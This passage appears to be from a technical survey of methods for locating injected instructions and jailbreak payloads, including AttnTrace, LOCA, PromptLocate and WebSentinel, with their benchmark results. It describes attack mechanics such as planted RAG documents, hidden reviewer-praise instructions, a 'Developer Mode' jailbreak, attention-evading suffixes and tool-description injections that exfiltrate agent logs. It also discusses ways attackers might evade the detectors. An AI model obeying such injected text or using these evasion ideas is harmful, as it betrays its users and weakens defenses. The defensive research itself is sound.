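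The score has two other limits that changing the reply would not fix. The length of a gradient has no sign, so a word that pushes the model toward refusal can score as high as one that pushes it toward compliance. The score also measures sensitivity to small changes in a token's vector, which can have a very different effect from removing the token. *Computational Safety for Generative AI* (Chen, 2026) classifies it as a sensitivity measure.

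Gradients also have trouble with redundancy, as the four-piece attack illustrates. There, *a* asks for Bob's favorite phrase, and *b* and *c* both state it. Suppose each piece could be partly present, with a strength between 0 and 1. A smooth formula that matches the table of outcomes is

*v* = *a* · (*b* + *c* − *bc*)

When every piece is fully present, the gradient is 1 for *a* and 0 for *b*, *c* and *d*. The occlusion scores are the same, for the same reason.

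Noise may be a bigger problem in long inputs. *AttnTrace* includes a gradient method that explains the actual response instead of a fixed reply. On the MuSiQue documents, where the attacker's instruction appears five times, its precision was 0.06. About 6 of some 112 passages contained injected text, so random selection would score about 0.05. The repeated instruction can't account for all of the low precision, since occlusion scored 0.17 on the same test. *AttnTrace* attributes the result to noisy gradients, especially in long contexts. Token Highlighter works on individual jailbreak prompts, which are usually much shorter, so this result doesn't show that it fails on them.

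### Measuring attention to each passage

AttnTrace itself scores passages by how much attention the response gives them:

1. Give the model the context followed by the response it produced.
2. For each context token *i*, average its attention weights over all response tokens, layers and heads. Call the result *A*(*i*).
3. Score each passage by the average of *A*(*i*) over its *K* highest-scoring tokens.
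4. Repeat with random subsets of the passages, then combine the scores.

With *L* layers, *H* heads and a response of |*Y*| tokens, the average in step 2 is

*A*(*i*) = (1 / (*L* · *H* · |*Y*|)) · Σⱼ Σₕ Σₗ attentionₗ,ₕ(*i*, *j*)

where *j* runs over the response tokens. The final score of passage *t* over *B* subsets is

score(*t*) = (1/*B*) · Σ_b [*t* is in subset *b*] · (average of the top *K* values of *A*_b(*i*) in *t*)

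The bracket is 1 if the subset contains the passage and 0 otherwise. By default *K* is 5, and there are 30 subsets, each with 40% of the passages. As written, the formula divides by the number of subsets, not by the number that contain the passage. A passage appears in 12 subsets on average, and one that appears in 15 gets a score about 25% higher just because of the extra appearances. Dividing by the number of appearances would remove this source of noise.

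Averaging only the top tokens helps because most tokens in an influential passage receive little attention, so averaging over all 100 words would dilute the few high values.

The random subsets deal with redundancy. In each head, the attention weights on all the tokens add up to 1, so several texts that call for the same output have to share them. The head first gives each token a match score β and then converts the scores into weights:

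weight(*j*) = e^β(*j*) / Σᵢ e^β(*i*)

If *m* important tokens have match scores within Δ of the highest among them, none of them can have a weight above

1 / (1 + (*m* − 1) · e^(−Δ))

With one important token in each of five identical copies, Δ is 0 and the limit is 1/5. If the scores differ by up to 1, the limit rises to 0.40. The researchers also checked this in a context of fixed length, where the highest attention weight on an important token fell steadily as they added planted documents.

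Keeping only 40% of the passages weakens the competition for attention between copies of an instruction. If there are five copies, a subset that contains a given copy also contains, on average, 1.6 of the other four. Random masking also removes some of the copies, but it relies on the output changing. AttnTrace keeps the response fixed and uses only the attention weights, so a subset can be informative even if the attack works on every subset drawn.

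The following results are for HotpotQA, a set of questions that each take several facts to answer. For each question, the context held 50 retrieved texts, five of them false documents from the attacker. Each method returned five texts, so its precision and recall were equal.

| Method | Precision and recall | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.33 | 1.6 |
| Plain average of attention | 0.75 | 0.8 |
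| Keep-one | 0.77 | 2.1 |
| TracLLM | 0.80 | 135 |
| AttnTrace | 0.95 | 8.1 |

Averaging the top tokens and drawing subsets account for the rise from 0.75 to 0.95. The advantage over TracLLM depends on the attack and the model. With Qwen-2-7B instead of Llama-3.1-8B, AttnTrace scored 0.99 on HotpotQA against 0.89 for TracLLM, but the two scored almost the same on repeated instructions in long documents, where AttnTrace was still many times faster.

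Attention also works when the parts of an attack depend on each other. When one injected text contained a phrase and another contained the request for it, AttnTrace and TracLLM both had a recall of 0.98, but AttnTrace took 21 seconds and TracLLM took 389. A harder test cut each instruction into four segments and scattered them through a long document. AttnTrace found 77–87% of the affected passages, depending on the collection, while RAGOrigin, which scores each text separately, found 28–37%. These inputs left out the user's own request, because current models mostly resisted the attack when that request was present.

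### Passages, sentences and words

Attention is less useful for finding which words matter within a passage. The highest weights often fall on periods and other separators, possibly because the model uses those positions to collect information about the preceding sentence. In the four-piece example, a heat map of the page might highlight the period after "Bob's favorite phrase is 'Pwned!'", even though the period isn't the payload.

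Sentences seem to be about as fine as the method can go. The researchers divided the same MuSiQue documents in three ways, with three copies of the instruction in each document. Every method setting returned five pieces:

| Size of piece | Precision | Recall | Attack success after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1% |
| 100-word passage | 0.69 | 0.93 | 1% |
| Sentence | 0.91 | 0.69 | 3% |

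Recall is lower for sentences mostly because only five are returned, which limits it to about 0.76. Removing those five sentences was still nearly enough to stop the attack, which had succeeded 77% of the time before removal.

### Borrowing another model's attention

Companies that sell access to a model usually keep its attention weights private. For outputs from such models, the researchers gave the context and the response to Llama-3.1-8B and used its attention instead. When instructions were planted in MuSiQue documents, this method found 92% of the affected passages for GPT-5, and removing the passages it selected lowered the attack's success from 60% to 0%.

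As with RoPE-LIME, these scores describe the substitute model, not the attacked one. They were still a good guide because both models can connect an instruction to an answer that obeys it. A string that works only because of a quirk in the attacked model might not stand out in another model.

The researchers also tried this on a real 18,350-word research paper containing a hidden instruction for AI reviewers to praise it. GPT-4o-mini reviewed the paper and strongly recommended acceptance. The method used Llama's attention and took 36 seconds to give its highest score to the passage with the hidden instruction. An investigator would still have to delete the instruction and ask for another review to learn whether it changed the verdict.

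### Attacks that try to avoid attention

An attacker who knows about AttnTrace could try to write text that controls the output without drawing much of the model's attention. The researchers simulated this by automatically searching for 20 extra tokens that would both make the model give a chosen answer and keep the average attention on the planted text low. They made the attack easier by measuring attention in only one layer.

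The attacks still succeeded in 94–98% of cases, depending on whether the extra tokens came before or after the planted text. But AttnTrace identified the planted text every time, and removing it cut the success rate to 2%, the same as with no attack. It was difficult for the search to lower its attention penalty below 0.3 while still getting the chosen answer, whereas clean texts usually scored below 0.1.

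This is good evidence that AttnTrace resists one kind of evasion. However, the contexts were short, with ten clean documents and one planted text. The attacker also reduced the average attention over the whole text, whereas AttnTrace's score uses the top five tokens. A stronger attacker would target that score directly, or add harmless text that draws attention and fills the five slots in AttnTrace's output.

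### How optimized suffixes take over the end of the prompt

In a jailbreak, the harmful request loses attention as the attack gets stronger. *Attention Slipping* (2025), by the same three researchers as Token Highlighter, compares the attention on the request with and without the surrounding jailbreak text. They used GCG, an automated search for a string of apparently meaningless characters that makes a model comply when added to the end of a request. On Gemma2-9B, the request's attention in the median head fell from about 80% of its normal level at the start of the search to about 30% at the end.

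Any added text can take attention from the request, so the researchers also replaced random parts of finished jailbreaks with the letter "x". As they masked less of the text, the attacks succeeded more often and the request received less attention. The same pattern appeared with two other types of jailbreak. The wording, not just the extra length, is therefore a likely cause of the drop in attention, but these results don't establish that the drop makes the attacks work.

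Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, tested the cause by interfering with the model. They generated 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma2-2B, a small model, and traced where the suffixes' influence goes. The influence that mattered went to the chat template, the fixed text that the software places after the user's message to mark the start of the model's turn.

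In one experiment, researchers took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked attention from the suffix to the template tokens in every layer. Nearly all of the attacks failed. Blocking attention from the suffix to the opening words of the reply stopped them only occasionally. In another, they paired 300 failed attacks with successful ones that made the same request, then copied the attention output at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one, without changing the failed prompt. Most of the failed attacks then worked.

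Ben-Tov and colleagues also repeated the blocking test after writing an affirmative opening into the reply themselves. For most suffixes, blocking the link to the template still stopped more than 60% of the attacks. The suffixes therefore do more than get the model to say "Sure", so Token Highlighter's score, which is based only on that opening, could miss part of their effect.

To measure how much each part of the prompt contributes, Ben-Tov and colleagues go beyond attention weights. A token can have a large weight but carry little information, so they look at what the heads actually add to the last template token. If *Y*ᵢ is the vector that token *i* contributes in a layer and *Y* is the sum of these vectors, the dominance of a set of tokens *T* is

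dominance(*T*) = ⟨Σ_{*i* in *T*} *Y*ᵢ, *Y*⟩ / ‖*Y*‖²

The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. The dominance scores of all the tokens add up to 1. In the later layers, GCG suffixes had about 1.5 times the dominance of other suffixes, including random characters, formatting requests and a handwritten jailbreak. The request itself contributed almost nothing. Suffixes that worked on more kinds of request tended to be more dominant, with a moderate correlation peaking at 0.55 in one layer.

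In a further test, the researchers selected the 1% of links from the user's message to the template that had the highest attention, and cut their strength to a tenth. This didn't require knowing which tokens the attacker had written. On three models, attack success fell from 60% to between 9% and 24%, while scores on two general benchmarks fell by about two points at most. The mechanism therefore matters beyond the model they studied most closely. But the handwritten jailbreak's lower dominance suggests that ordinary-language attacks such as the parrot play may work differently.

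### Finding the changes that restore a refusal

*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) uses patching to explain individual jailbreaks. Its method, LOCA, starts with a harmful request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers. LOCA then looks for a small set of changes to the model's internal values on the jailbreak version that makes the model refuse.

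The changes need to be ones that people can interpret. LOCA therefore uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a token's vector into many directions, some of which correspond to recognizable concepts such as "harmful request". The steps are:

1. Match each token of the jailbreak to one in the original request, repeating or skipping tokens to make the lengths equal. Template tokens match one to one.
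2. For every token and direction, estimate how much closer the jailbreak would come to the original refusal if it had the original's value in that direction.
3. Make the change with the best estimate.
4. Recalculate the estimates and repeat, up to 20 times.

LOCA measures closeness with the KL divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities, here those for the first token of the reply. If **h**ᵢ is the jailbreak's vector at token *i*, **h**′ᵢ is the matching vector from the original request, and **u** is a direction, the estimate is

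(gradient of the divergence at **h**ᵢ · **u**) × ((**h**′ᵢ − **h**ᵢ) · **u**)

A negative value means the change should bring the model closer to refusing. This estimate distinguishes changes that help from changes that hurt, which the length of a gradient does not. Recalculating it after each change accounts for interactions between changes, since the best second change may depend on the first.

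On Llama-3.1-8B, LOCA restored the refusal with an average of six to eight changes in the early layers. At layers deep enough for it to work reliably, it needed an average of 9 changes on Gemma-3-27B, 10 on Qwen-3-8B and 12 on Gemma-2-2B. Two earlier methods generally failed even after 20 changes. LOCA took about 7 seconds to make 20 changes. It doesn't check whether earlier changes have become unnecessary, so the final set may not be the smallest.

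The position of the changes depends on the layer. On Llama, they were mainly in the user's message at layer 3. There was no strong preference at layer 7, and by layer 15 they had shifted toward the chat template. Most of the changes at layer 15 were therefore to tokens the attacker didn't write, and those still in the user's message were mostly on punctuation.

Kumar and Ahuja describe one example in detail, a jailbreak that tells Llama it is in a privileged "Developer Mode". At layer 11, two changes were enough to produce a refusal: strengthening a concept linked to harmful requests at the template's label for the assistant's turn, and weakening a concept linked to writing code at a closing bracket and period in the user's message. At layer 3, LOCA needed five changes. The first was at part of the word "fabricating", in a sentence telling the model to make up answers it didn't know, which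 is a useful lead for finding the payload. But the last strengthened a concept linked to harmless questions, and the researchers couldn't explain why that would help produce a refusal.

LOCA worked about as well when Kumar and Ahuja matched the tokens of the two prompts at random, so a change shouldn't be read as a correction to a particular word. They suggest that most tokens in the original request carry a similar safety signal, so it matters little which one supplies the value. If so, a change at "fabricating" makes that position look more like part of a plain harmful request. It doesn't show that deleting the word would have the same effect.

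LOCA also depends on the first token of the reply. In 10% of the Llama cases, the refusal and the successful jailbreak began with the same word, so LOCA had little difference to work with. For example, one jailbreak asked for a set of numbered writing tasks, and the reply began with the Roman numeral "I", which matches the "I" in "I cannot". When Kumar and Ahuja had a judge model read the full responses to 50 Llama jailbreaks after 20 changes, LOCA still stopped more of them than the earlier methods did.

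### Removing features that the attack activated

Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, got a much less encouraging result. They tested 30 attack prompts on Llama-2-7B-chat, and four succeeded. For each attack and a harmless counterpart, they graphed the model's internal features (directions similar to those in LOCA) and how they influenced each other. They then set the three most active features that appeared only under attack to zero, but all four attacks still worked.

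The three features made up only about 15% of the new activity, so the rest may have been enough to sustain the attack. Wagle and colleagues also suggest that other features compensated for the missing ones. This would be redundancy inside the model, with the same consequences as two copies of an instruction on a page. The three features also may not have been important to begin with, since a very active feature can have little effect on the output. The graphs also covered only the model's earlier layers.

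The choice of comparison is also a problem, because features that appear only under attack could represent a change of subject rather than how the attack got past the model's training. In one of the successful cases, the harmless prompt asked about cooking and the attack moved from cooking to explosives. LOCA avoids this by comparing two prompts that make the same harmful request. It also picks changes by their estimated effect and restores values from a real refusal instead of setting them to zero. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other. Removing three features failed in all four attempts, but the Wilson interval for the success rate runs from 0 to 49%, so the experiment can't rule out that it would often work.

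Wagle and colleagues found that attacks were more likely to succeed when they changed the paths of influence through the graph, with a correlation of 0.46, but only four attacks succeeded. On 500 further pairs of prompts about unrelated subjects, the measure returned zero every time because the graphs in each pair had so little in common.

### From internal positions back to words

A vector in a later layer holds information from many earlier tokens. When patching points to a template token, it shows where the model has gathered the information behind its decision, but not which words supplied it. An investigator could block attention from the template to one piece of the input at a time and see when the refusal returns. In the four-piece attack, however, blocking *b* would leave *c* in place, as with occlusion. Information from *b* could also reach the template indirectly, through a later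 period token, and blocking the direct link wouldn't stop it. Internal evidence, like the outcome function, doesn't show who wrote a piece.

A more practical approach is to use internal scores to shortlist passages, then test those passages by changing the input. Five passages have only 32 subsets, so an investigator can remove the rest of the document and test every subset. At 20 runs per subset, this takes 640 runs and finds all the minimal sufficient subsets and blocking sets among the five passages. If all five together don't reproduce the attack, the shortlist may lack a necessary piece. The investigator can also test the document with the five passages removed. If the attack still works, the remaining text contains another copy of the payload.

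## Searching for injected text with a trained detector

PromptLocate, from Jia and colleagues, looks for text that resembles an injection, using a small model trained to recognize hostile instructions. The methods described so far all work from the attacked model's output, either by changing the input and comparing outputs or by examining the calculations behind one output. PromptLocate ignores the output and never queries the attacked model, so it can analyze attacks on commercial services that reveal neither their weights nor their probabilities.

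### How PromptLocate works

The detector is a modified version of DataSentinel, which puts an instruction before the text it is checking. The instruction tells a language model to repeat a secret key and ignore everything that follows. If the reply lacks the key, something in the text has probably diverted the model from this instruction, so DataSentinel flags the text.

DataSentinel learned from whole samples, so Jia and colleagues also trained their version on 500 clean fragments and 500 contaminated ones. Each contaminated fragment joins the beginning of a clean text to the beginning of an injected one, which teaches the model to react to incomplete instructions. PromptLocate then follows these steps:

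1. Split each sentence into segments, with a boundary wherever the meaning changes sharply from one word to the next.
2. Find the shortest opening stretch of the text that the detector flags. Mark its last segment as part of an injected instruction and remove it.
3. Look for injected data (material supplied for the attacker's instruction to work on) between this segment and the previous marked instruction. Mark and remove any that turns up.
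4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the detector accepts what is left. Then look for injected data after the last marked instruction.

Step 1 represents each word's meaning as a vector, called an embedding, and compares neighboring words by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Jia and colleagues tried five similarity thresholds on 556 validation samples and chose 0. In one of their tests, the resulting segments averaged 11 words.

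Step 2 uses a binary search, which takes about log₂ *n* calls to the detector for *n* segments. Each test starts from the beginning of the text, so the detector can recognize an instruction spread over several segments that look harmless separately. (The paper describes the tests this way, but its pseudocode tests only the stretch still being searched.) The search assumes that a flagged stretch stays flagged when more text is added to it.

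Step 3 needs another approach because injected data may contain no instruction for the detector to find. It relies on the data being out of place. Suppose the search has marked segments *p* and *q* as instructions, and the method is considering whether the segments from *p* + 1 to *j* are injected data. It calculates a contextual inconsistency score:

CIS(*j*) = log *P*(*R* | *s*, *C*) − log *P*(*R* | *s*, *C*, *D*)

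Here *D* is the suspected data, *R* is the rest of the text before *q*, *C* is the text before *p* without anything already marked, and *s* is the user's instruction. A positive score means that *R* is less likely with *D* in front of it, so the two probably don't belong together. The method chooses the smallest *j* for which the score is positive and the detector accepts the remaining text. If no *j* qualifies, it marks everything between *p* and *q*. The probabilities come from GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

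Suppose the page's four pieces appear in the order *d*, *a*, *b*, *c*, followed by another sentence about the meeting, *e*. The detector should flag *d* and *a* together but not *d* alone, so the search marks *a*. No instruction remains, so the method looks for data after *a*. Removing only *b* would probably give a negative score, because *b* makes *c* more likely. Removing both *b* and *c* should give a positive score, because Bob's favorite phrase doesn't lead naturally to a meeting. The result is {*a*, *b*, *c*}, which is correct if the attacker wrote all three, but the method would give the same result if *b* came from an honest fan page.

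These rules also produce some predictable errors. If exactly one segment follows the last instruction, the pseudocode marks it without calculating a score, even if it is clean. The search can also miss the words leading up to an instruction, because it marks the segment that completes a recognizable command. In one example from the paper, it found the command but not the greeting and signature around it.

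### Benchmark results

The main test uses OpenPromptInjection, a benchmark with seven tasks, including spam detection, sentiment analysis and summarization. Each task serves both as the user's request and as the attacker's, which gives 49 pairs. Jia and colleagues ran seven attacks against Llama-3-8B, each on 100 samples per pair, or 4,900 samples per attack.

They compared PromptLocate with keep-one, occlusion and Shapley values, applied to the same segments. Each of these three had one version that returned only the top-scoring segment and another that returned every segment scoring above a fixed threshold. The main measure, ROUGE-L, compares the returned text with the injected text by their longest shared sequence of words, and is 1 when the two are identical.

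PromptLocate scored 0.94 to 0.98 across the seven attacks, while the other methods scored 0.21 to 0.78. The table gives ROUGE-L, then precision / recall by word, for two of the attacks. The Combined Attack joins several handwritten tricks, and NeuralExec surrounds the instruction with optimized strings.

| Method | Combined: ROUGE-L | Combined: precision / recall | NeuralExec: ROUGE-L | NeuralExec: precision / recall |
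|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-one, top segment | 0.42 | 0.65 / 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.99 / 0.63 |
| Keep-one, threshold | 0.41 | 0.39 / 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.66 / 0.80 |
| Occlusion, top segment | 0.44 | 0.70 / 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.99 / 0.62 |
| Occlusion, threshold | 0.45 | 0.55 / 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.94 / 0.67 |
| Shapley, top segment | 0.40 | 0.68 / 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.97 / 0.63 |
| Shapley, threshold | 0.48 | 0.56 / 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.91 / 0.72 |
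| PromptLocate | 0.97 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.99 / 0.96 |

The second benchmark, AgentDojo, has an AI agent use tools in four simulated environments, and an attacker's text appears in the result of a tool call. The agent ran on GPT-4o, which didn't provide the probabilities that the other methods need, so only PromptLocate has results. The success score measures how well the model carries out the attacker's task.

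| Environment | Samples | ROUGE-L | Precision / recall | Success score before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 144 | 0.96 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| Travel | 140 | 0.87 | 0.86 / 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| Slack | 105 | 0.81 | 0.97 / 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Workspace | 560 | 0.86 | 0.86 / 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.06 |

AgentDojo is probably more informative than OpenPromptInjection, which is easy for current detectors. In *PIArena*, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that the standard DataSentinel reduced the attack success rate from 44% to 0% on OpenPromptInjection, but only from 42% to 32% on AgentDojo. Jia and colleagues gave PromptLocate only contaminated samples, so their AgentDojo scores don't account for any attacks that a detector would have missed beforehand.

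*RedVisor* (2026) treats PromptLocate as a way to screen inputs and criticizes such methods for the delay from repeated scanning. The delay matters less in an investigation after an incident, and it grows more slowly than the length of the text. A 76-word sample took 10 seconds and a 356-word sample took 22, and the binary search accounted for almost all of that time.

### Attacks designed to evade it

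Jia and colleagues also designed eight attacks, all based on the Combined Attack, against particular steps of PromptLocate. They assumed the attacker knows how PromptLocate works.

| Target | Change to the attack | ROUGE-L | Success score before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Random position | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Splitting | Two injections | 0.94 | 0.20 and 0.37 | 0.08 and 0.03 |
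| Splitting | Extra periods | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Splitting | Merged with nearby clean text | 0.91 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Detector | Optimized separator | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Detector | Optimized separator and instruction | 0.91 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Data search | Data before instruction | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| Data search | Clean text mixed into the data | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.09 |

None of the attacks evaded the defense, and most of the changes made them much less effective than the ordinary Combined Attack, which had a success score of 0.50. The scores after removal are close to the lowest possible, which is above zero because the model sometimes gives the attacker's answer by mistake. For example, when both tasks were sentiment analysis, removing exactly the injected text still left a score of 0.06.

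The attacks on the data search did the most damage, but the search may be more vulnerable than they show. It looks for data only after an instruction, so putting the data before the instruction should defeat it. However, the Combined Attack's separator also contains an instruction, so the data probably still lay between two instructions.

The detector also seems more vulnerable to rewording than these results suggest. Geng and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite injections based on how the defense responded. On SQuAD, a set of short reading questions, 78% of the rewritten attacks succeeded against the standard DataSentinel, compared with 15% for the Combined Attack. They didn't test the version inside PromptLocate, which might resist rewording better.

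### Which parts of the method matter

The detector is poor at judging single segments. In the Combined Attack, it misses 63% of the contaminated ones even after the extra training (down from 81% for the standard DataSentinel). Jia and colleagues credit the group search and the data search for the good overall results. The following ROUGE-L scores come from versions with one or two parts changed:

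| Version | Combined Attack | Combined Attack at a random position |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Split by sentence | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Split by word | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Test segments singly | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Standard DataSentinel | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Standard DataSentinel, segments singly | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| No data search | 0.89 | 0.83 |

With the specially trained detector, the group search adds only 0.01. It matters much more with the standard one, so the extra training and the group search seem to be largely alternative remedies for the same weakness. (The group search also helped with the trained detector when an attacker split one injection across several product reviews.)

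A detector that misses most segments can still do well because of the data search. In the ordinary Combined Attack, the injected text is at the end of the sample, so once the detector has found one segment near the start of the injection, the data search can mark everything after it. This is less useful when clean text follows the injection, and scores do fall when the injection is at a random position.

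Splitting by meaning also helps mainly when the injection is inserted at a random position, where it can begin in the middle of a sentence. In that case, 72% of the segments with injected words contained only injected words, compared with 55% when the researchers split by sentence.

### Why perturbation methods do worse here

These results seem to contradict the TracLLM experiments, in which keep-one had a precision of 0.94 on MuSiQue. They differ mostly because the tests use different definitions of success.

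PromptLocate's test requires a method to return every injected word, including those that have no effect on the output. A method that returns one segment of about 11 words can't include them all. On NeuralExec, the segment that keep-one ranked highest was almost entirely injected text (precision 0.99) but contained only 63% of the injected words. This limits the ROUGE-L score to about 0.77, however well the method ranks segments. Wang and colleagues instead let each method return five much longer passages and accepted any overlap with the injected text.

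Using a threshold lets a method return more segments, but one fixed threshold is a poor fit for this benchmark. The scores come from the probability of the whole response, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. It is usually far smaller for a summary than for a one-word answer. Jia and colleagues chose the threshold on samples where the attacker's task was sentiment analysis, which has short answers, so it was probably too high for the long ones. (They say that they chose the threshold with the smallest similarity score, which would be the worst one. This is probably a slip, since the threshold more than doubled keep-one's score on some attacks.)

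The benchmark also includes attacks that failed, whereas Wang and colleagues traced attacks that had worked. If an injection had no effect, the response came from the clean text, and a perturbation method that correctly attributes it to that text gets no credit. The precision of keep-one's top segment is consistent with this explanation. It was 0.30 to 0.41 for the four attacks with success scores of 0.28 to 0.36, and 0.54 to 0.99 for the three with scores of 0.47 to 0.50. The attacks differ in other ways too, so their success rates may not account for the whole gap.

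PromptLocate still did better at stopping attacks. Removing the text it found reduced NeuralExec's success score from 0.50 to 0.06, while the other methods reduced it to between 0.10 and 0.17. For the simplest attack, which adds an instruction without a separator, the score fell from 0.28 to 0.08 with PromptLocate and to between 0.15 and 0.26 with the other methods. But PromptLocate removed nearly the whole injection, while half of the other methods could remove only one segment. A fairer comparison would let every method remove the same number of words from attacks that had succeeded.

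The two methods disagree because the detector finds text that looks injected, while perturbation finds text that changed the output. Running both can be informative, since text that the detector flags but whose removal has no effect may be left over from a failed attack.

### What a detector can't find

PromptLocate depends on detection twice. It runs only after something else, such as a user's complaint, has flagged a problem, and even then it stops immediately if its own detector classifies the text as clean.

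The method also depends on the attacker giving an instruction. If the user asks whether a book review is positive and the attacker adds an invented complaint about the plot, the review contains a false claim but no command. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their method would have limited effect in such cases. When Geng and colleagues planted false documents in a question-answering database, the attacks succeeded 81% of the time without a defense and 44% with the standard DataSentinel. Methods that trace the output suit this case better, because a false document changes the answer just as an instruction does.

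Long inputs are another problem. *AttnTrace* reports that the standard DataSentinel flagged every clean document in a set averaging about 11,000 words. If PromptLocate's detector behaved the same way, its binary search could stop wherever the text became long enough to cause a false alarm. *AttnTrace* reduced the problem by using attention to select three passages and giving only those to DataSentinel. The false alarm rate fell from 100% to 6%, but DataSentinel then missed up to 21% of attacks, depending on the attack type.

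The method is of little use on an ordinary jailbreak, where the user wrote the whole message. Jia and colleagues tested PromptLocate on jailbreaks and got ROUGE-L scores of 0.95 and 0.96 for two types, but they had inserted the jailbreaks into unrelated clean text. The test shows that the method can find where a jailbreak begins and ends, but not that it can find which part makes the jailbreak work.

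### Web pages, images and agents

In *WebSentinel*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), from the same research group, found that PromptLocate did badly on web pages. They collected pages from five attacks, some of which use no explicit instruction. One adds a form that collects personal information, and another makes invisible changes to the page's pixels. They measured the overlap between the true and predicted sets of segments with the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of segments in both sets divided by the number in either. PromptLocate averaged 0.173, and their own method, WebSentinel, averaged 0.987.

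The averages include clean pages, where the correct answer is to return nothing. DataSentinel, which decided when PromptLocate should run, flagged at least 95% of the clean pages in four of the five categories. But false alarms aren't the main reason for PromptLocate's low score, because its average on contaminated pages alone was only 0.194.

WebSentinel extracts the parts of a page that an attacker might use, such as pop-ups, forms and comments, then uses GPT-4o to judge whether each one fits the rest of the page. Its score on the form attack fell from 0.981 to 0.179 without the surrounding page, because a second form asking for the same details looks suspicious only beside the first. The researchers chose which parts to extract with five particular attacks in mind, so WebSentinel may do less well on an attack that uses other parts.

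Other work from 2026 extends the search to new kinds of input:

- *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) tested models that look for injections in images of web pages. Two models detected attacks almost equally well, with average precision of 0.751 and 0.752, but their scores for also pointing to the injected text were 0.047 and 0.426. A correct warning can therefore come with the wrong location.
- *DriftNet* (2026) trains a model on records of agents' actions and identifies the step at which an injection entered. It was exactly right for 98.7% of 775 attacked records. It locates steps, not words, so finding the responsible sentence takes a further search.
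- *PI-Hunter* (2026) doesn't wait for an alarm. It explores an agent's environment for hidden injections, and in one test with Gemini 3.1 Pro it found 83% of the compromised sources, compared with 26% for a simpler search.
- *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) looks for sentences that conflict with the user's instruction, without training on particular tasks.

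## Do attacks depend on small payloads?

The claim that attacks depend on small payloads can mean two things. The first is that the payload is a small share of the whole input. A 20-word instruction in a 10,000-word page fits this description even if all 20 words are necessary. The second is that most of the attacker's text could be removed without weakening the attack. This may be true of a 2,000-word jailbreak that fills the whole message but depends on one sentence.

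### Short injections in long documents

*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tests short injections in research papers, résumés, code changes and email threads, which range from thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. One injection is about 50 words long, well under 1% of a 10,000-token paper. On Llama-3.1-8B, an instruction with no added tricks raised the share of papers rated 8 or 9 out of 9 from 3% to 100%. Newer models can also be vulnerable. On GPT-5.6, an injection that posed as a message from someone in authority produced the attacker's intended result 61% of the time, averaged over the four tasks, compared with 8% without an injection.

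The payload in these attacks is therefore a tiny share of the input. The comparison shows that the attack fails without the injection, but it doesn't test whether the injection would work without the document. The TracLLM experiments provide that evidence, since single planted passages usually worked alone.

Longer documents don't seem to offer much protection against injections. In tests of coding agents, *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) found only a weak, statistically insignificant drop in attack success in longer files.

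The position of the injection can matter more, but no position is best everywhere. In code review, Liu and colleagues measured a success rate of 0.53 for injections at the front and 0.87 at the end. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), which studies attempts to plant false memories in agents, Kimi-K2.6 was instead most vulnerable when the attack was inside the document, especially toward the beginning or middle, while position made only a modest difference to GPT-5.5. An investigator therefore can't rely on searching only the end.

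### Concentration within an injection

There is less evidence on whether the effect is concentrated within the injected text. In the Slack test described earlier, removing the 73% of injected words that PromptLocate found nearly stopped the attack. The other 27% may also have been necessary, because removing any 73% of the words would stop an attack that needs all of them. To show that the 27% were unnecessary, an investigator would have to delete only those words and check that the attack still works, or shrink the injection with delta debugging.

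The *LongPIBench* results include a more direct comparison, between a bare instruction and the same instruction with text added to make the model drop its original task. When Llama-3.1-8B summarized emails, the bare instruction succeeded 21% of the time. Versions with one kind of added text succeeded 20–21% of the time, and a version that combined several kinds succeeded 25% of the time. With 100 email threads per test, these rates are too close to tell apart, so nearly all of the effect came from the instruction. The added text mattered much more when Qwen3-8B screened résumés, where the bare instruction succeeded 58% of the time and the combined version 92%.

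### When components reinforce or replace each other

Hu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Log-To-Leak*, tested the parts of an injection more systematically. They attacked an agent that used GitHub, by adding text to the description of another tool the agent could see. The aim was to make the agent send a record of its work to the attacker after finishing the user's task. The injection has a core, which gives the instruction, and three supporting components, called A, B and C here. The researchers tested the core with every combination of the other three:

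| Text used | Success rate | Expected if effects added |
|---|---|---|
| Core alone | 0.124 | |
| Core, A | 0.260 | |
| Core, B | 0.298 | |
| Core, C | 0.271 | |
| Core, A, B | 0.576 | 0.434 |
| Core, A, C | 0.624 | 0.407 |
| Core, B, C | 0.343 | 0.445 |
| All four | 0.668 | 0.581 |

The last column, which is not in the paper, adds each component's separate gain to the rate for the core. For A and B, this gives 0.124 + 0.136 + 0.174 = 0.434. The measured rate is 0.576, so A and B seem to reinforce each other. For B and C, the measured rate is 0.343, below the sum of 0.445, which suggests that their effects partly overlap.

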